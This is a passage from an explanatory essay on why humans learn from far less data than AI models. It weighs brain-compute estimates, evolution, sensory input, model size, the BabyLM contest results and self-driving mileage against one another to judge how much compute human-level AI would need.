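|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end of range | 1e13 | 5.7e21 FLOP | 88,000 times |
| Carlsmith, central figure | 1e15 | 5.7e23 FLOP | 880 times |
| Carlsmith, high end of range | 1e17 | 5.7e25 FLOP | 9 times |
| Median of older estimates | 1e18 | 5.7e26 FLOP | 0.9 times |
| Carlsmith, under 10% chance of needing more | 1e21 | 5.7e29 FLOP | 0.0009 times |

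The older median comes from *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018), which uses estimates from 3e13 to 1e25 FLOP/s. The highest estimate is for simulating the brain's chemistry. Carey calculated that if compute kept growing at its 2018 rate, the largest training runs would pass the median figure for an 18-year childhood within three and a half years. Growth slowed, and seven years later Grok 4 still fell slightly short of that figure. GPT-4's estimated compute is 37 times the childhood total implied by Carlsmith's central figure, so by that measure AI passed this point years ago.

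Much of the disagreement is about how closely a computer would have to imitate the brain. Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, treats 1e14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound for running a human-level system. He compares the problem to running old video games on PCs. A program that imitated a 1990 games console perfectly had trouble running at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, which was about 1,000 times faster than the console. Less exact programs ran the same games well on 25-megahertz PCs. Similarly, someone who understood how the brain learns might not need to imitate its cells.

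David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, replied that each synapse needs about 1,000 FLOP per second, where Byrnes assumes about 1. Dalrymple's figure is higher mainly because it accounts for learning. Slow processes inside brain cells may have little effect on what a person does in the next second, but they can affect how the connections change. This is a serious objection when comparing the brain with AI training. With 1e14 synapses, Dalrymple's figure would raise the brain's rate to 1e17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range.

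The estimates also suggest that the brain uses much more compute per word than a language model. At Carlsmith's central figure, 5.7e23 FLOP divided by 200 million words is about 2.8e15 FLOP per word. Llama 3.1 405B used about 2.4e12 FLOP per token in training, less than a thousandth as much. This fits the tradeoff between samples and compute described in an earlier section, where larger models and repeated training reduced the need for text. The comparison is rough because much of the brain's compute goes into seeing and moving.

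A developer can shorten the wall-clock time of a training run by spreading it over 100,000 chips, but a child's learning can't be split among many children and then combined. The comparison changes again when measured in experience time, because reading Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens aloud at 150 words per minute would take about 340,000 years.

### Evolution as earlier training

One objection to the word count is that evolution shaped the brain for hundreds of millions of years before any particular person was born. On this view, a newborn resembles a pretrained model, so comparing it with a network that starts from random parameters is unfair.

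Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold a trained brain. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which is one of four kinds and so carries 2 bits. That makes 750 megabytes, not the 3 gigabytes Patel gives. A model with 5 trillion parameters takes up 5 terabytes at one byte per parameter, nearly 7,000 times as much. Evolution can't have stored the strengths of 100 trillion synapses in the genome. Patel suggests that evolution found good settings and goals for learning, and that the equivalent of parameter training still happens within a lifetime.

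This is a good argument against treating a newborn as a pretrained model, but a small amount of inherited information can still greatly reduce the experience a learner needs. For example, DeepMind's Agent57 had a form of curiosity: it received extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, which helped it score above the human reference in all 57 Atari games. A rule like that takes little information to encode, but finding the right set of drives may be much harder, and evolution needed an enormous number of lifetimes to do it.

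Counting those lifetimes would reverse the comparison of compute. Carey considers simulating 1e25 brain cells for a billion years, at 1 to 1e10 FLOP per cell per second. This would take between 3e41 and 3e51 FLOP, at least 600 trillion times Grok 4's compute. But AI developers don't have to repeat evolution, and AI systems also benefit from it, because people with evolved brains designed them and wrote the text they learn from. It is clearer to count one lifetime of learning and list the inheritance separately, as with the settings that AlphaZero inherited.

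### Blind and deaf people

Patel points out that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, although they receive much less sensory data. This is evidence against the idea that rich sensory data explains why people need so few words. Deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading also take in far fewer than 200 million words. Byrnes makes the same argument, citing people who are both deaf and blind as well.

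The strength of this argument depends on how much of a person's sensory information comes through the eyes. Byrnes recalls a figure of more than 99% but notes that it is controversial. If that figure is right, a blind child receives less than a hundredth of the usual amount, which by the essay's estimate is less than the information in the large text collection. But the essay guesses that hearing, touch and the other senses together provide about as much information as sight, in which case a blind child would still receive 15 times as much as the text contains.

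Either way, the argument shows that people don't need the full amount of visual data, but not that they could learn as well from words alone. A blind child can still handle a cup, drop it and hear it break, which a text-only model can't do.

### Larger brains

Larger models need less text to reach the same loss, and the brain may be larger than any current model. Patel puts frontier models at roughly 5 trillion parameters and the brain at 100 trillion synapses. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, the brain is about 20 times as large as those models.

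Patel replies that the Chinchilla formula limits the saving in data to a factor of about ten, however large the model. A brain-sized model would save even less. Suppose a model with 5 trillion parameters learns from 100 trillion tokens. By the corrected fit of Besiroglu and colleagues, a model with 100 trillion parameters could match it with about 21 trillion tokens, which is less than a fivefold saving. The larger model would still need 100,000 times as many words as a person hears. Even allowing for the doubts about the formula described earlier, size alone seems unable to explain most of the gap.

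It is also unclear whether the brain has more capacity than a frontier model. A 2021 study by Beniaguev and colleagues found that imitating a single brain cell required an artificial network with five to eight layers, which suggests that a synapse may be worth more than one parameter. Byrnes, by contrast, argues that the brain may use many synapses to do the work of a single connection, so counting synapses could overstate its capacity by 100 to 1,000 times. The brain would then be equivalent to a model with 100 billion to 1 trillion parameters, smaller than Patel's frontier model, and size couldn't explain its efficiency.

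### What people already know

A person who tries a new video game already knows that ladders are for climbing and that spikes are dangerous. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this knowledge helps. They built a simple game in which the player must collect a key and reach a door while avoiding enemies and spikes. They then made other versions that kept the layout and rules but hid or changed familiar cues. They recruited 120 people for each version, and nobody played twice.

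| Version of the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes |
| Objects look like plain blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Background looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Objects have misleading appearances, such as a ladder drawn as fire | 6.1 minutes |
| Background looks like platforms and ladders, and no two of these look alike | 7.6 minutes |
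| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 minutes |
| All these visual cues hidden | 20 minutes |

In the original game, nearly everyone collected the key before going to the door. When the key and door were both plain blocks, only 42 of 120 players reached the key first. With all visual cues hidden, players died 40 times on average instead of about three, and they moved almost at random. Many gave up, so the 20-minute average may be too low.

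These results show that existing knowledge matters a great deal, but they don't show that it explains the whole gap. In an even simpler game, people needed about 3,000 key presses, or 6,500 after Dubey and colleagues changed its appearance. An AI system designed to explore unfamiliar situations needed about 4 million in both cases. That is about 1,300 times as many as people needed in the original game and about 600 times as many as they needed in the altered one.

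Hiding all the visual cues slowed people by a factor of 11. At 3,000 key presses per minute, 20 minutes of play comes to about 60,000 presses, still 67 times fewer than the AI system needed in the simpler game. The main game was too large for the AI systems of the time to solve. Players with no visual cues still knew that things fall down and that the left arrow key moves a character left, so the experiment can't show how someone with no relevant knowledge would learn. The AI system is also from 2017, and later systems learn faster.

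Prior knowledge can also make learning worse. In another small game, people saw a princess, assumed that reaching her was the goal and ended the game without finding the hidden rewards. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

Many comparisons of this kind have unfair starting points, including the one between AlphaStar's 13,300 years of play and a human player's much shorter practice. The essay argues that AI systems also learn quickly once they have enough background knowledge. A frontier language model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its instructions once. This is called in-context learning, because the model uses the text in its input without changing its parameters. It is a fair objection to the claim that AI always needs thousands of examples. However, the model loses what it learned once the text is removed from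 its input, while a person can remember it for years. Patel's argument about hundreds of experts concerns lasting changes to the model, where AI is much less efficient.

### Training on a child's supply of words

Researchers can test the gap more directly by giving a language model about as many words as a child hears. The BabyLM contest has invited them to do this every year since 2023. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes two standard categories, limited to 100 million and 10 million words. The rules on the BabyLM website allow at most ten passes over the data, so a model in the larger category can process up to a billion words. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the rules don't limit FLOP, so entrants can still use larger models to get more out of each word.

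The results depend heavily on the skill tested. BLiMP, one of the contest's tests, checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in each pair. Guessing would score 50%. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models trained on 100 million words did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters trained on trillions of tokens. On GLUE, a set of tests that includes answering questions about a passage, the small models did worse than both the Llama model and people.

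The 2026 results show a similar pattern. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) lists 80.75% as the best English BLiMP score in the contest's multilingual category in its May snapshot of the rankings. On EWoK, a test of basic world knowledge that also asks models to choose between two options, the best score in the 100-million-word category was only 59.5% in September, according to *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026). With 10 million words, models can still learn some grammar but almost no world knowledge. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reports 71.2% on BLiMP and 49.1% on EWoK for a model with just 12 million parameters.

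The 180,000-fold gap is therefore misleading for basic grammar, because models can learn most of it from as many words as a child encounters. World knowledge is much harder to learn from that many words. This fits the view that children get most of their world knowledge from watching and handling things, but it could also mean that the models learn poorly from text.

The contest also gives some evidence about in-context learning. Charpentier and colleagues considered using in-context learning to test the models but found that 100 million words weren't enough for it to work reliably. They cite earlier research in which the necessary mechanism appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or 12 to 25 times as many words as a person takes in by adulthood. So even if background knowledge explains how AI can learn quickly, current models need far more text than a person does to acquire that ability.

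Other popular explanations for why children learn efficiently did poorly. One is that adults teach them simple things first. Many entrants ordered their training text from easy to hard, but the best results came from changes to the model's design or training task. Feedback from a larger model produced some good results, but scores were generally higher without it. The only 2025 entry that trained on images did worse than the organisers' own models. Charpentier and colleagues think the image data they supplied may have held entrants back, so this result is weak evidence against the value of sight.

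A model with good scores may still learn differently from a child. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* compares the order in which models and children learn words. For the contest's standard GPT-2 model, the correlation between the two orders was negative, so the model tended to learn early the words that children learn late.

### Learning to drive

Driving is probably the most popular example of human sample efficiency. A learner needs about 20 to 30 hours of practice. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles by themselves on public roads, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised driving system. At an average of 30 miles per hour, these distances come to 6.7 million and 330 million hours.

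The ratio depends on whether the learner's earlier life counts. Patel includes about 16 years of experience with the physical world and still finds that the companies needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. At 16 waking hours a day, 16 years is about 93,000 hours:

| | Compared with 30 hours of lessons | Compared with 16 years awake |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 220,000 times | 70 times |
| Tesla | 11 million times | 3,600 times |

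Tesla's figure fits Patel's range, but Waymo's is well below it. Neither company's mileage is a true sample count, because cars cover many uneventful miles that add nothing to training, and Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. The standard is also lower for new drivers, who only have to pass a test and who crash often. A company that wants to run thousands of driverless cars needs a much better safety record, and rare dangers take many miles to find.

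According to the essay, the model also has to fit inside the car. The computer in recent Teslas has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The brain has thousands of times more synapses than that, and small models need more data to reach the same performance. Waymo and Tesla also choose their methods to make the safest car, and they have little reason to use fewer miles, since their cars are driving them anyway.

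Byrnes accepts that comparing 30 hours of driving lessons with a company's whole dataset is unfair, but argues that a fair comparison would still favour people. Suppose a developer gave a general learning system 18 years of experience in virtual worlds, along with videos and books, and then 30 hours in a real car. Byrnes argues that no existing system could learn to drive this way, because if one could, a company would already have used this much easier method.

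The essay agrees that some ideas are missing but treats hardware as a large part of the problem. It gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, the Atari system, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That version would need over 1,000 times as much memory as Tesla's current computer. Two years of continuous driving is 17,500 hours, nearly 600 times as long as the lessons but less than a fifth of a 16-year-old's waking life.

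### Opposite conclusions about compute

Patel, Byrnes and the essay's author all accept that today's models learn from far more text than people do. They disagree about why, and therefore about how much compute future systems will need.

Patel concludes that people learn fundamentally more efficiently and that enlarging current models won't close the gap. But Patel doubts that this matters much for common office tasks, because a company can pay to train a model once and use it in billions of sessions, while every human worker has to learn the job separately. Patel expects AI to have more trouble with jobs that regularly bring unfamiliar problems, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

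The essay argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons, and that developers can close much of the rest with known methods. Because many of these methods use more compute per sample, it predicts that training a human-level system will take at least 1,000 times the compute that the best consumer graphics card could provide.

Byrnes expects researchers to find a very different learning algorithm, closer to the brain's, and guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level system from scratch. Byrnes bases this guess mainly on estimates of the brain's compute, and less on sample efficiency. The card in *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* performs 8.3e13 FLOP/s, so over 18 years it would perform about 4.7e22 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of Grok 4's training compute.

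The brain estimates give Byrnes some support. Across Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, a person grows up with fewer words and less compute than Grok 4 used. If the range is right, greater compute alone doesn't explain how the brain learns from less data. But the person and the model end up with different abilities, and the estimate leaves out evolution. Calculation speed may not be the main limit either. A commenter on Byrnes's post calculated that a model with as many connections as the brain would need about 100 such cards, because a single card can't read its memory fast enough. Byrnes replied that the brain's knowledge would fit into a much smaller model.

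The evidence for the essay's explanation is incomplete. Making a model the size of a brain would cut the text it needs by less than a factor of five, and hiding familiar cues slowed Dubey's players by a factor of 11. Both factors are small next to the 180,000-fold gap, and multiplying them would be meaningless because they come from different tasks. Sensory experience would have to account for much of the rest, but nobody has yet shown that it reduces the text a model needs by that much.

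A version of Byrnes's driving test could help settle the dispute. Researchers could give a large model a childhood's worth of video, sound, touch and speech, let it act in a simulated world, and record its training compute and what it can do at the end. If known methods produced a system with roughly the abilities of a 12-year-old, the essay's explanation would look much stronger. If they failed even with far more compute than the brain uses, the failure would favour Patel's and Byrnes's view that people learn in a way researchers have yet to discover.
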